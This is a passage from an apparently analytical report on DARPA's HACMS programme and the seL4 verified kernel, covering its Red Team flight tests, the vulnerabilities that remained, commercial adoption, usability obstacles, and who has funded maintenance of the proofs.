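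The Phase 2 test was harder on the kernel. After failing to get in remotely, the Red Team was given root access to the Linux partition, meaning it could run any code there with full administrator privileges, as if it had already hacked the camera software. The attackers could destroy that software, and did so on the quadcopter in mid-flight, but they could not get out of the partition or disturb either aircraft's operation.

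The 2017 flights were closer to demonstrations than to open-ended tests, because the team chose the attacks in advance. Both attacks failed. In one, a doctored maintenance device in the helicopter's USB socket released a virus designed to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. In the other, the camera software was malicious, as if a supplier had tampered with it, and was designed to reroute the helicopter into a simulated no-fly zone.

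DARPA writes that it was willing to risk the lives of two test pilots during such a flight, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions one safety pilot. The accounts may describe different flights. Cofer and colleagues say the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and take over, so either way the risk was smaller than DARPA's wording suggests.

In August 2021 DARPA took the SMACCMcopter to DEF CON, a large hackers' convention in Las Vegas, and for the first time let anyone try to hack it. Air Force Magazine reports, on the word of DARPA's programme manager, that nobody succeeded, but doesn't give the number of attempts. The challenge was good publicity but added little to the Phase 2 result. Some of the visitors were very skilled, but they had only the length of the convention, whereas the Red Team had worked for six weeks with full documentation. Gernot Heiser's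 (2021) announcement that seL4 had "defeated the hackers comprehensively" therefore claims too much for this event.

### The ground vehicles

Much less is public about the ground team, which DARPA assembled from separate bidders including Carnegie Mellon University, Princeton, the research laboratory HRL and General Motors. Later in the programme, HRL led a new group that included NICTA, Galois and the US Army's vehicle research centre. This group built tools to help non-experts combine verified and ordinary software. seL4 ran on both the group's research vehicle, a small army robot, and its second vehicle, a self-driving truck for moving tanks and similar loads.

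Carnegie Mellon University's *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017) gives the fullest account of one group's work. The researchers proved that a robot with a particular steering and braking controller would not run into obstacles, provided the robot and its surroundings matched their mathematical model. Since the real world may not match the model, one of their tools also generated a monitor, a small program that checks for mismatches during driving. If it finds one, the vehicle switches to a safe mode.

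The main condition for avoiding a collision is that the vehicle must always be able to stop in time. In simplified form, a vehicle with speed v, reaction time t and braking strength b needs a distance to the nearest obstacle of more than

v × t + v² / (2b).

At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, this is 1 + 10 = 11 metres.

The Carnegie Mellon group also dealt with false satellite signals, which can give a vehicle the wrong position. Its software compared the satellite position with readings from other sensors, such as those that count wheel turns. If the satellite data show that the vehicle has moved 50 metres and the wheel data show 5, at least one of them is wrong. In a live demonstration, a research robot called LandShark used these methods to stop safely in front of an obstacle. The group also tested the approach on an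 American-built car, and lists both aircraft and the army truck among the vehicles on which it deployed its technology.

### The weaknesses that remained

The Red Team reported "no memory corruption failures, mathematical operation faults, or security isolation compromises" in the formally verified components it tested in the last phase. It added that the vehicles, though only research prototypes, resisted most forms of attack better than nearly all systems already in service.

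Cofer and colleagues reproduce this verdict but do not mention the Red Team's next paragraph, which says that the final vehicles still had critical vulnerabilities in their communications. For nearly every critical weakness of this kind in the original vehicles, the Red Team found a corresponding one in the new versions. These weaknesses matter because the radio link is the first part of a drone that a remote attacker reaches, but the Red Team's report leaves the details to a separate assessment, so it is hard to judge what an attacker could have done with them. The report says that DARPA decided early on to leave many aspects of communications security out of scope, and that the developers never claimed to have proved their cryptographic protection secure.

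Some of the other weaknesses came from specifications. One aircraft left its permitted area because the specification for its geofence did not match what people intuitively wanted. The Red Team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had a poor model of how quickly it could slow down.

The stopping-distance formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the model assumes braking of 5 metres per second squared, but on loose ground the real figure is 2.5. The vehicle then needs 1 + 20 = 21 metres to stop. If it follows its specification and brakes at 11 metres, it will hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, even though its code has no errors. A monitor might notice that the vehicle is slowing too little, but perhaps not early enough to prevent the crash.

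The Red Team also found that non-experts misunderstood what the verification tools guaranteed, overestimated their protection, and built insecure systems as a result. This is worrying for a programme that wanted ordinary engineers to use its tools, although Boeing's experience shows that engineers can learn to use them well.

### How much did the proofs add?

The tests compared vehicles with almost no protection to vehicles with encryption, memory-safe code, partitions, proofs and several rounds of expert criticism. HACMS introduced these measures together, so the tests cannot separate their effects. Encryption and authentication alone might have stopped the original hijacking of the quadcopter. To test the proofs fairly, DARPA would have needed a third vehicle, which it did not build, with the same architecture and the same care in its design but an unverified microkernel.

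The number of tests was also small. Suppose a vehicle has one exploitable flaw, and a team as good as this one has an even chance of finding it in six weeks. Two such attacks would both miss it

½ × ½ = ¼

of the time. Two failed attacks are therefore only moderate evidence that no flaw exists.

The attackers' failure to escape the Linux partition in the Phase 2 test was evidence about the partition, and so about seL4 and its configuration. Encrypting the radio link cannot restrain an attacker who is already inside, and Ivory does not restrict what the attacker's own code does in that partition. The test does not show that the proof was necessary, since many carefully written kernels without one might also have held for six weeks.

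A second reply is that tests are the wrong way to measure a proof, because a proof also covers attacks that nobody has tried. Darren Cofer, who led the air team's work at Rockwell Collins, said in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) that the proof was "the important result from the program". On this view, the Red Team was there to find mistakes in the assumptions and in the connections between verified parts, and the seL4 team describes the in-flight attack in much the same way. The argument is sound for the properties that the team proved, but it does not apply to the encryption, most of the build tool or the isolation of Linux, where the proofs were missing or incomplete.

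What HACMS shows also depends on what counts as formal methods. Fisher and colleagues include the rules of a programming language such as Ivory, which they place at the cheap and weak end of a scale, with proofs like seL4's at the other end. By that definition, most of the security improvements in HACMS came from formal methods, and the programme supports its premise well. But the results are less informative for a government deciding whether to pay for full proofs of correctness, because the cheaper methods may account for much of the improvement.

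### Has nobody ever hacked it?

DARPA says that "to this day, the system has yet to be successfully hacked". Cofer went further in 2017, telling Aviation Today that the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". But the air team's formal report to the government, *Secure mathematically-assured composition of control models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2017), claims security only "against many classes of cyber-attack".

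In the published tests, nobody took over the rebuilt aircraft by radio or escaped from a partition on board. But the threat model left out several attacks that a real enemy would consider. It excluded radio jamming, which would still cut the aircraft off from its operator, and faults in the processor. It also excluded hardware tampering by someone with tools and an hour alone with the aircraft, although the USB demonstration covered one simple kind of physical access.

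An attacker could also use only valid commands. Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that "no straightforward mitigation is possible" if someone steals an authorised user's identity, because the drone is supposed to obey that user even when ordered to crash. Memory safety and isolation would not help, because every component would be following its specification. A geofence can limit how far the drone goes, but it does not prevent a crash inside the permitted area, and the Red Team had already got one aircraft past its geofence.

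In 2017 the Red Team reported that vulnerabilities "remained at the end of the program", which is hard to reconcile with Cofer's statement that year. DARPA's statement can be true if "hacked" means seizing control of the aircraft or breaking out of a partition, but it is misleading as a description of everything the testers found.

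## Who uses the results, and what has held others back?

seL4 runs in electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO, in a voice system for air traffic control, and in government systems that nobody has named publicly. No public account identifies a military system in regular service that came out of HACMS. seL4 has been hard to use for companies without ties to its creators, and neither the Pentagon nor civilian regulators generally require proofs like seL4's.

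### What came of the transition studies

DARPA calls the handover of research results to military or commercial users "transition". In the last phase of HACMS, researchers did several transition studies with the staff of existing military programmes. Fisher and colleagues write that every study produced a report on which HACMS technologies could help, and that some included a proof of concept on part of the system. A study could therefore be completed without changing any system in service.

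| Target of the HACMS study | Later public work on similar systems |
|---|---|
| Small ground robots | Proofs of concept and a demonstration |
| Add-on kits that make military trucks drive themselves | Tools applied to convoy trucks |
| Operators' controls for machinery on ships | No named system |
| Networked weapons | No named system |
| Satellites | A software platform in development |

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* reports that the agency successfully applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks after the helicopter tests. It also says the tools have reached parts of the US government and defence and commercial companies, but it does not name any system in service that uses them.

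Work on using seL4 in ground robots was still at an early stage in 2026, about nine years after HACMS had studied small ground robots. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes ARSENAL, a project to move software that the US Army uses on many of its robots onto seL4. The developers had working proofs of concept but still had to finish the integration, add security functions and demonstrate the result. At the same summit, the engineering company DornerWorks planned to show seL4 on the Throwbot 3, a small robot that police and soldiers throw into dangerous places to look around.

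The satellite work has produced a more complete platform called CHSS, a base for spaceflight software that runs on seL4. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force Research Laboratory created it. To ease the switch for satellite builders, DornerWorks is writing a component that runs their old flight software in a virtual machine. Engineers can then move programs out of the virtual machine one at a time and have a working system after every step, much as Boeing did with the helicopter. The project's description mentions no satellite in orbit.

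Some government use is probably secret. Heiser writes in *seL4* that the kernel is "deployed in national security systems", without naming any. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 since 2016 and, according to the seL4 Foundation, has spent the last few years building products and systems on it. Galois reports verifying a network driver for "a deployed system" that it does not identify. All three sources have a stake in seL4's success, but together their statements make some government use very likely. Outsiders cannot tell how many such systems exist or how much they depend on the proofs.

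HACMS also laid the groundwork for two Galois spin-offs, Tangram Flex and ExistX, according to Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*.

### Two requests from Congress

According to Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, the programme's success led to a clause in the U.S. *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019*, which became law on 13 August 2018. The clause directed the Pentagon to study formal languages for writing software and "other methods and tools developed under various programs such as the HACMS program". The Pentagon does not appear to have published the result.

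Seven years later, the Senate Armed Services Committee went beyond requesting a study and directed the Pentagon to develop "a comprehensive strategy" for moving DARPA's formal methods into production. The directive is in the committee's report on the U.S. Senate's *S. 2296* (2025), the defence bill for fiscal 2026. The strategy was still a draft in May 2026, when Shull (2026) presented it on behalf of the Pentagon in *Provable Security* and asked industry for comments.

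Shull claims "over 20 successful transitions" to military acquisition programmes, but the slides don't name them. The figure seems to cover all of DARPA's formal methods work, and the HACMS studies show how much the meaning of "transition" can vary, so the number isn't a count of fielded systems. Shull also says that a 2025 Pentagon assessment found benefits for cost, quality and schedule in a purchase that used formal methods, but gives no figures.

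The obstacles Shull lists include a shortage of experts, the difficulty of fitting specialised tools into normal development, and the lack of any policy that rewards adoption. The slides also list a "misconception" that formal methods are prohibitively slow and expensive. It is too early to call this a misconception, because DARPA is still funding work to find out. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months with each of the military services, which will measure the money, time and expertise that adoption requires. Shull expects the work to continue until 2028.

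The Pentagon is also considering a scale of "ratcheting levels", which would let a programme start with cheap methods and add stronger ones where needed. Each level includes something a contract could require.

| Level | What the contractor would deliver |
|---|---|
| 1 | An automatically extracted description of the system's architecture |
| 2 | Automated descriptions of every valid input at every interface |
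| 3 | A certificate that the software is memory-safe |
| 4 | Models, with proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | Specifications of functional correctness, with proofs of security against defined threats |

Only the fifth level resembles what the NICTA team did for seL4. A contractor might reach the third level largely by writing in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. Starting low is reasonable, since the SMACCMcopter withstood its first attack before it ran seL4. But contracts that stopped at the third level would create little demand for proofs of correctness.

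### Civilian products

Four companies have built, or are building, civilian products on seL4.

| Product | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| NIO's SkyOS | System software for electric cars | In cars since 2024 |
| MEP's SureVoice Solid | Voice communication for air traffic and shipping | On the market |
| Kry10 OS | Operating system for industrial and other embedded computers | On the market |
| Neutrality's Atoll | Shared servers for several customers | In development |

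Neither Heiser nor the seL4 Foundation reports how many units any of the companies has sold, or whether their products use a verified configuration of the kernel.

NIO's cars are probably the largest civilian use of seL4. The company first used it in the ONVO L60 in 2024 and has since added it to updated versions of other models. Heiser describes the cars as mass-produced but does not explain why NIO chose seL4.

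The proofs may not fully apply to NIO's cars. They cover only a single processor core, whereas the main computers in modern cars usually have several. The seL4 Foundation calls the mixed-criticality (MCS) version "indispensable" for uses such as cars, but that version had no correctness proof for any processor when the L60 went on sale, and by late 2026 it had one only for RISC-V. If NIO uses the MCS version on Arm, or runs one kernel across several cores, its cars depend on an unverified configuration. They would still benefit from seL4's design and from fixes for the bugs that earlier proofs exposed, but NIO could not claim that the kernel in its cars is proved correct.

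The seL4 Foundation says MEP chose seL4 to keep processes separate so that its system would be available around the clock. If the software that records conversations crashes, for example, controllers should still be able to talk to pilots. Other microkernels separate processes too, so MEP's choice shows demand for isolation but not necessarily for a proof.

Kry10 says it is building systems for many government and commercial partners, but does not name them. It has written a manual for customers who need safety certification. In the manual's approach, developers isolate the program that runs a factory machine from the program that stops it when a person comes too close, so that a fault in the first cannot disable the second. Kry10's abstract describes the manual as a step towards certified systems, so the manual is not evidence that a regulator has approved one.

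Neutrality wants to run software from different customers on the same server, with a mathematical proof that one customer cannot interfere with another. This needs more than seL4 can currently offer, because servers have many cores and the kernel's security theorems have not been proved for Intel-type processors. The seL4 Foundation says Atoll will extend the existing correctness proof, so the promised guarantee has not yet been proved.

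ABB, which makes control systems for power grids and transport, has evaluated seL4 but has not announced a product. It wants to run safety-critical controls on the same hardware as less important software, and to update that software without recertifying the controls. European rules now require regular security updates throughout the long lives of such systems, which gives ABB a reason to isolate the controls from the other software.

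### Are phones and other cars using seL4?

The largest numbers that people associate with L4 come from an older, unverified kernel rather than seL4. It ran on the 1.5 billion devices that NICTA's technology reached through Qualcomm. Apple employs an engineer in Sydney who works on L4 kernels and chairs seL4 conferences, but the seL4 Foundation does not say that any Apple product contains seL4.

Carmakers are willing to use a microkernel without a proof like seL4's. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, puts the number of cars with BlackBerry's QNX, an unverified microkernel, at over 275 million. But this does not show how much carmakers value a proof, because QNX is also decades older than seL4 and comes as a complete operating system.

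### Why seL4 is hard to build on

On Linux, a programmer can save a file or send data over a network with a few lines of code. seL4 has neither function built in, so someone first has to supply a driver for the disk or network card, then add a file system or network software, and then decide which components may communicate with each other. Heiser calls the kernel "the assembly language of OSes" for this reason.

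A kernel small enough to prove correct thus left every early user with much of an operating system to write.

A company does not have to write proofs to use seL4, but it needs people who can design a fast and flexible system around the kernel. Few people can do this well, and they take a long time to train. In the first decade or more, according to *seL4*, most successful deployments either involved the kernel's creators closely or came from companies that had hired several graduates of UNSW Sydney.

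A company that wants to verify its own components needs proof experts, who are also scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 study that put the number of formal methods experts worldwide at under 5,000. That number has probably grown, since more universities now teach proof assistants. But the Trusted Computing Center of Excellence, a non-profit that promotes seL4 and similar technology, said in 2026 that there still seemed to be no curriculum designed specifically to prepare students for such work.

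Speed is a smaller obstacle, at least on one core. Fisher and colleagues report that a standard message takes 227 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on an older, unverified L4 kernel, a difference of about 10%. Researchers at UNSW found a larger slowdown on several cores, where only one core can use the kernel at a time. The locks that enforce this can add around 50% to the time critical operations take. The researchers propose running a separate kernel on each core to avoid the locks.

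seL4 also fits some hardware badly. An engineer at Neutrality explains in the seL4 Foundation's abstracts that the kernel expects to find an Intel-type processor in an older operating mode, which modern servers have already left by the time they load it. On Arm, developers fix the layout of memory when they compile the kernel, but an Arm server reports its layout only at startup. Someone has to solve such problems before seL4 can run on a new class of machine, even if the kernel's main code is correct.

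Martin Dehnel-Wild, Kry10's chief scientist, puts much of the blame on the field itself. He says it has promised too much, its tools are painful to use and barely work together, and researchers have stayed in the lab instead of supporting customers. Dehnel-Wild sells a product based on seL4, so he has an interest in arguing that the remaining problems are solvable. Still, DARPA makes a similar complaint about the tools, calling them less polished than ordinary ones.

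Even the vocabulary can put people off. An engineer at Amazon Web Services who wanted colleagues to try model checking called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" instead. Fisher and colleagues say the neutral name helped the method spread.

### What Microkit and LionsOS change

Microkit is a toolkit for systems whose structure stays fixed while they run. The designer lists the programs, the memory each may use and the channels between them, and the toolkit sets up the corresponding capabilities. This suits a drone or an industrial controller, whose main programs are known in advance, better than a cloud server, where customers constantly start and stop programs.

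LionsOS, an open-source operating system from UNSW, supplies many of the parts that seL4 lacks. It divides them into small modules, which seL4 isolates from one another. A general-purpose system such as Linux needs complicated rules for sharing memory, processor time and the network among programs its designers cannot predict. LionsOS lets a system's designer choose a simple rule for one use and replace the module containing it if that use changes. Most components in its example system, a shop's payment terminal, have fewer than 500 lines of code.

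Drivers show the difference best. The LionsOS driver for the Ethernet controller in the i.MX8 chip has 569 lines, and the Linux driver for the same controller has 4,775. Proof effort grows roughly with the square of the size of the specification. If the two drivers' specifications differ in size by the same factor as their code, verifying the Linux driver would take about

(4,775 / 569)² ≈ 70

times as much work. The specifications may well be closer in size than the code, because both drivers control the same hardware, so 70 is only a rough indication. *seL4* adds that a second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver. That is encouraging, although a student on the creators' own project has better help than most companies could find.

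Nobody can rewrite every driver, so LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine. The payment terminal runs its graphics driver this way. An intruder who took over the driver could change what appears on the screen but should not be able to reach the network software. Heiser advises against using such drivers for safety-critical devices because each includes a large amount of Linux code. The isolation also depends on hardware that restricts where a device can write in memory, and seL4's verified configurations do not yet account for that hardware.

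LionsOS already runs the seL4 Foundation's website, and Heiser reports that other organisations are putting it into products. He concludes that usability used to be the biggest barrier to adopting seL4, but that systems such as LionsOS and Kry10 OS have "now addressed" it.

Other users' experience suggests that the problem is only partly solved. Galois and DornerWorks needed a verified Ethernet driver and kept an existing one in C, because LionsOS's driver framework and programming language were still young and the project was short of time and money. Large systems were also hard to assemble with Microkit, so the UNSW group built another tool, Acacia, to generate the necessary descriptions. The Trusted Computing Center of Excellence said in 2026 that something closer to "plug-and-play" was still "badly needed", even for companies that only want to try seL4.

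### Did military contracts create a civilian market?

The managers of HACMS hoped that military agencies would start requiring proofs of correctness in their contracts. Companies would then have to acquire the necessary skills and tools, which they could reuse for civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. AFCEA reported early in the programme that transfer to industry for commercial use was already planned.

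Nine years after the managers published this hope, the Pentagon has not taken the first step on a large scale. In his slides, Shull lists the lack of policy as an obstacle and asks companies how the government should describe such requirements and check the results. A few contracts may well have required proofs, but the Pentagon would have little need to ask these questions if it required them routinely.

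The civilian uses came about in other ways. The Chinese carmaker NIO, which did not need a proof to win American military contracts, could adopt seL4 because the kernel was open source. HACMS may still have helped by paying for improvements to seL4 and making it famous. None of the civilian deployments that Heiser lists is a medical device.

The seL4 Foundation also describes a deadlock in civilian regulation. Investors will not pay to improve verification technology until it has a market, the market will not grow until authorities require the technology, and authorities will not require it until it is more mature.

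European rules may ease this deadlock a little. Standards bodies are writing a technical standard for operating systems under the Cyber Resilience Act, and authorities will presume that products meeting the standard comply with the law. Early drafts did not mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would also have had to produce weaker evidence, such as scans for memory errors that a proof had already ruled out. June Andronick, of Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, proposed adding formal verification as a way to establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafting group has accepted all three additions, though the standard is not final.

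The additions would officially recognise proofs but probably not require anyone to produce one, since the standard offers them as ways to reduce risks. The additions would also do little for the products the HACMS managers had in mind, because most medical devices fall outside the act.

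## Who has paid to keep the proofs up to date?

Governments have paid for most of the upkeep whose funders are known. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, stopped supporting the seL4 team in 2021. American, British and German agencies have since paid for much of the work, along with a few companies and the members of the seL4 Foundation. Announcements of this funding usually name the funder but not the amount.

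### Why a finished proof needs more work

The 2009 proof would be as good today as it was then if nobody changed the kernel, the compiler or the hardware. But it covers one version of the code on one kind of processor, and users want others. In an email to a user who asked whether the proofs could keep up, Gerwin Klein (2015) listed new features, simpler interfaces and better performance as the main reasons for changing seL4. He added that bugs, a common reason for changing other code, were not a reason to change the verified code.

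Klein called predicting the cost of repairing a proof "a bit of a black art". Many changes are easy to estimate, but a change to something central can invalidate much of the proof. The team therefore often tried new features without verifying them, and some features stayed on an experimental branch for a long time. Anyone who wanted a verified feature that was not on the team's agenda had to pay for it.

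New hardware often requires work on the proofs. Even a new circuit board with a familiar processor used to need a proof expert, because the proofs depended on details such as the memory addresses of the board's devices. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), the proofs once held for only 5 of the 29 boards that seL4 supported.

Each new compiler version also requires a new check, because the proof that the binary matches the C code applies to one compiler's output. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation had to fix a problem with GCC 14.2, which mistranslated the call that RISC-V programs use to give up the processor.

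Proving a new property can also break existing proofs. Early work on time protection, the defence against timing leaks, repeatedly broke seL4's correctness proofs. The seL4 Foundation reports that Rob Sison's group has since removed the main cause by changing its approach.

Maintaining the proofs takes more work as the number of verified configurations grows. Kolanski, Andronick and Klein (2022) point out in *seL4 verification roadmap* that any improvement to the kernel's code requires updated proofs for every verified configuration.

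### Ten years for the mixed-criticality version

The mixed-criticality (MCS) version, which lets seL4 limit how much processor time each program uses, shows how long an update can take. *It's Time* (Lyons and Heiser, 2016) described an early design, and *Scheduling-Context Capabilities* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2018) presented a more developed one. The developers merged the MCS version into the main kernel in release 11.0.0, dated 19 November 2019 on the seL4 forum. According to the seL4 release notes, it was unverified but "under active verification", so the proof had begun by then.

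MCS added about 15% to the kernel's code. By the rough rule that proof effort grows with the square of code size, verifying it would take 32% more effort (1.15² − 1 = 0.32), or about 3.5 person-years on top of the original 11. The true figure is probably higher because the change affected existing invariants throughout the kernel.

In 2024 the seL4 Foundation described a small loop in the new code that illustrates the difficulty. A program gets its processor time back in portions called refills. The first refill must last at least twice as long as the kernel's slowest operation, or the program might have no time left after entering and leaving the kernel. If the first refill is too short, the kernel keeps merging it with the next one until it is long enough.

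Suppose the minimum is 20 microseconds and the refills are 8, 7 and 10. The kernel merges the first two to get 15, which is too short, then adds the third to get 25 and stops. But if the program's whole budget were 15 microseconds, the kernel would run out of refills before reaching 20. To prove that the loop always ends, the team needed a new invariant, that no program's budget is ever below the minimum, and every kernel operation had to preserve it.

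The table gives the steps and their funders.

| Step | Date | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2016–2018 | Probably Data61 and UNSW, where the designers worked |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | By 2019 to January 2022 | Probably HENSOLDT Cyber and the US Department of Homeland Security |
| Start of the proof about the C code | By 2022 | seL4 Foundation |
| Framework of theorems for about 500 C functions | After the start of the C proof | XCalibyte, through a donation |
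| Completion of the C proof on RISC-V | By July 2026 | DARPA, through PROVERS |
| Port to 64-bit Arm | Under way | DARPA, through PROVERS |

Kolanski and colleagues list the department, the Foundation and HENSOLDT Cyber, a German security company, as funders of MCS, but don't say who paid for which part. The Foundation's share is clearer from its *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, which also asks for more money to finish the verification. XCalibyte makes tools for finding faults in code.

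Lack of funding was at least part of the reason for the delay. An old seL4 roadmap had already deferred the correctness proof to the last quarter of 2020. In 2022 Proofcraft had funding to begin the C proof but not to finish it. The proof was completed only after DARPA started PROVERS in 2024. The seL4 Foundation expects the C proofs for MCS to be finished in the third quarter of 2027, presumably including the Arm version.

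### Why CSIRO ended its support

NICTA became part of CSIRO's Data61 in 2015, while HACMS was still running. Trustworthy Systems (2021) says Data61 cut the seL4 team from over 50 people to fewer than 20 in two years, although the team was attracting millions of dollars a year from funders such as DARPA and HENSOLDT Cyber. According to Heiser, Data61 did not replace people who left or renew fixed-term contracts, and projects fell behind as a result.

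When the seL4 Foundation began in April 2020, CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* described it as an independent and neutral organisation for funding and steering the kernel's development. Heiser later said the main reason for creating it was the danger of relying on a single organisation.

In May 2021 CSIRO announced that it would no longer maintain the seL4 team. A spokesperson called formal methods "a mature area of technology" that was "now well supported outside the organisation", according to iTnews in *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*. CSIRO planned to move the staff to AI projects or let them go. It had money for new work, having announced A$100 million over four years for five growth areas, including AI, earlier that month. The government had also set aside A$50 million for a national AI centre within Data61.

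On 3 June, CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, gave the Australian Senate a further reason for dropping the seL4 team. He said that because seL4 was mature and open source, it was "difficult to see an opportunity to build an industry in Australia". Sadler's *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* reports that Marshall also regretted the lack of royalties from two billion mobile devices, but those devices ran the older L4 kernel, not seL4.

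Heiser answered in a series of posts on his blog, microkerneldude. In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021), he argued that the research was unfinished even though seL4 was ready for use. The MCS proof was incomplete, no operating system could rule out timing leaks, and the multi-core kernel had no proof. Some of this work had no funding, and CSIRO had just returned US Air Force money for the work on timing leaks.

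Microkerneldude's *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021) disputes that seL4 had little to do with AI, since HACMS had used it to protect self-driving vehicles. It also points to start-ups that came out of the seL4 team's work, and to secure communication devices built on the kernel that the Australian Army used every day.

A third post, microkerneldude's *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021), compares what CSIRO told different audiences. Data61 told unions that it would leave areas that lacked critical mass, were not at the cutting edge "and/or" had too little market demand. Heiser argues that weak demand is hard to reconcile with strong outside support. The contradiction is less clear than he suggests, because "and/or" means that Data61 was not necessarily saying seL4 lacked demand.

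Heiser was defending his own group, and his posts are the main source for some of these events. He says an internal review four years earlier had placed the team among Data61's six best. But he mentions a later external review that seemed to criticise the team, partly for living off past work.

Heiser has turned out to be right about the research, since all three gaps he named were still at least partly open in late 2026. Marshall's argument about the national benefit was stronger. Australia would bear the whole cost and receive only part of the benefit, like a single firm that pays for an open-source proof. A national agency can therefore act rationally when it stops funding work that is well worth its cost to the world.

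### UNSW, Proofcraft and the Foundation

Heiser says UNSW had no warning of CSIRO's decision to drop the seL4 team. Within two weeks, UNSW's School of Computer Science and Engineering agreed to fund the team until the end of 2021. Heiser told iTnews that this money was a "very important buffer" that gave him time to find other funding (*UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*). Brookes reports in *China, Singapore line up for dumped CSIRO seL4 team* that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and Singapore's research agency A*STAR had shown interest in acquiring the team.

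CSIRO had assured partners that it would complete their projects. But according to microkerneldude, one partner ended a multi-million-dollar project after paying most of the money, and the others transferred theirs to UNSW.

Heiser later called the episode "a near-death experience for seL4". By his count, 13 people stayed with the team, 10 moved elsewhere in the seL4 community and 10 left the community. With nine newcomers, the team had 22 people in January 2022. He also saw a benefit in that more organisations now had their own experts. Previously, people who left the team had tended to leave the community as well.

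Proofcraft became the most important of these organisations for keeping the proofs up to date. It sells proof work, training and support, so in principle a customer who needs a particular configuration can pay to have it verified.

The Foundation asked for donations to a "continuity project" that would cover test equipment, releases and maintenance during the move. It also gained four premium members within a few weeks, and each took a seat on its board. The seL4 Foundation (2021) names them as Li Auto, NIO, the Chinese car-chip company Horizon Robotics and the trading firm Jump Trading. *seL4 Foundation and R&D Update* (Heiser, 2023) lists five new members, including Google and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and three departures.

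In 2025 the seL4 Foundation left the Linux Foundation and became an independent non-profit association under Swiss law. It says that it chose Switzerland for the country's neutrality and established rules for international non-profits, and that its purpose and internal structure have not changed.

### Public programmes after HACMS

DARPA's first successor to HACMS was CASE (Cyber Assured Systems Engineering), which was running in 2021. HACMS had mostly added protection to existing vehicles, while CASE aimed to help engineers design protection in from the start. The team led by Collins Aerospace, formerly Rockwell Collins, developed a framework for setting up seL4 systems with proofs that the running system matches its design.

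PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) followed in 2024. DARPA says the programme's tools will guide non-experts in designing software that is easier to prove correct and will reduce the work of repairing proofs. Collins again leads a team, whose partners include Proofcraft, UNSW, Kansas State University and DornerWorks. The team has run Collins's drone mission software, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4, in a simulation that used real computer hardware.

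As part of PROVERS, Proofcraft's engineers are trying to reduce the cost of upkeep by rewriting the proofs so that details such as a device's address can vary without affecting them. Klein reported in the seL4 Foundation's abstracts that the share of the 22 Arm boards with proofs rose from 13% to 90% in a year, or from about 3 boards to about 20. One new board needed no work from proof engineers. The figures come from the company that did the work, but the proofs are public, so anyone can check them.

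Germany created the Cyberagentur in 2020 to fund high-risk cybersecurity research, with money from its defence and interior ministries. Its programme on an "Ecosystem of formally verified IT" has five projects, two of which include improvements to seL4. The agency also pays for Kry10's work on a method for proving that several programs running on seL4 behave correctly together.

Britain's NCSC has paid for the proofs for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors, and seL4 Foundation slides list it as the only funder of that work. It also paid for the Foundation's new website and the new documentation site that opened in 2025. Both count as upkeep, because engineers can make little use of a proof if they cannot find out how to build on the kernel.

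DARPA's overview and the Foundation's announcements do not give the cost of any of these programmes. The nearest comparison is the HACMS air team's $18 million, much of which paid for work on the aircraft.

### How much comes from governments?

The table lists the main work on the proofs since HACMS and the funders that the developers and the Foundation name.

| Work | Public funders | Companies and the Foundation |
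|---|---|---|
| 64-bit Intel, correctness (2018) | DARPA | None named |
| 64-bit RISC-V, correctness and binary check (2020–2021) | None named | HENSOLDT Cyber |
| 64-bit RISC-V, integrity and confidentiality (2021) | Australian Research Council | None named |
| 64-bit Arm | NCSC | None named |
| MCS version | US Department of Homeland Security, DARPA | HENSOLDT Cyber, XCalibyte, seL4 Foundation |
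| Proofs that adapt to new boards | DARPA | None named |
| New work on tools for checking binaries | None named | seL4 Foundation |

Governments have probably paid for more than half of the upkeep, but the published information is too incomplete for a more precise estimate. Public funders appear in five of the table's seven rows, and companies or the Foundation in three. The rows differ greatly in size and the funders do not give amounts, so these counts cannot be read as shares of the cost. Some of the Foundation's money is also public, since the NCSC is a member, and the table leaves out the salaries that CSIRO and UNSW paid.

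In 2022, Heiser compared the budgets of the Foundation, his UNSW group and a planned consortium of carmakers. For every dollar in the Foundation's budget, the UNSW group had $3.50 and the consortium about $20. He thought spending on defence and industrial projects he was not involved in was probably much larger still.

So industry was ready to spend heavily on systems that use seL4 while the organisation responsible for the shared kernel had very little money, as the economics of public goods would predict.

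HENSOLDT Cyber is the main exception. The company was developing a RISC-V chip and wanted a verified kernel to go with it, so the proof made its product more valuable. Heiser has disclosed an interest in the company, so it may not have been a typical customer.

### Does lasting public funding mean failure?

One can read this history as a failure. seL4 has been verified for 17 years and runs in mass-produced cars, so the companies that rely on the kernel should by now be paying to maintain the proofs if they were worth their cost. Marshall's hope that the team would "create a company" around its work reflects a similar view.

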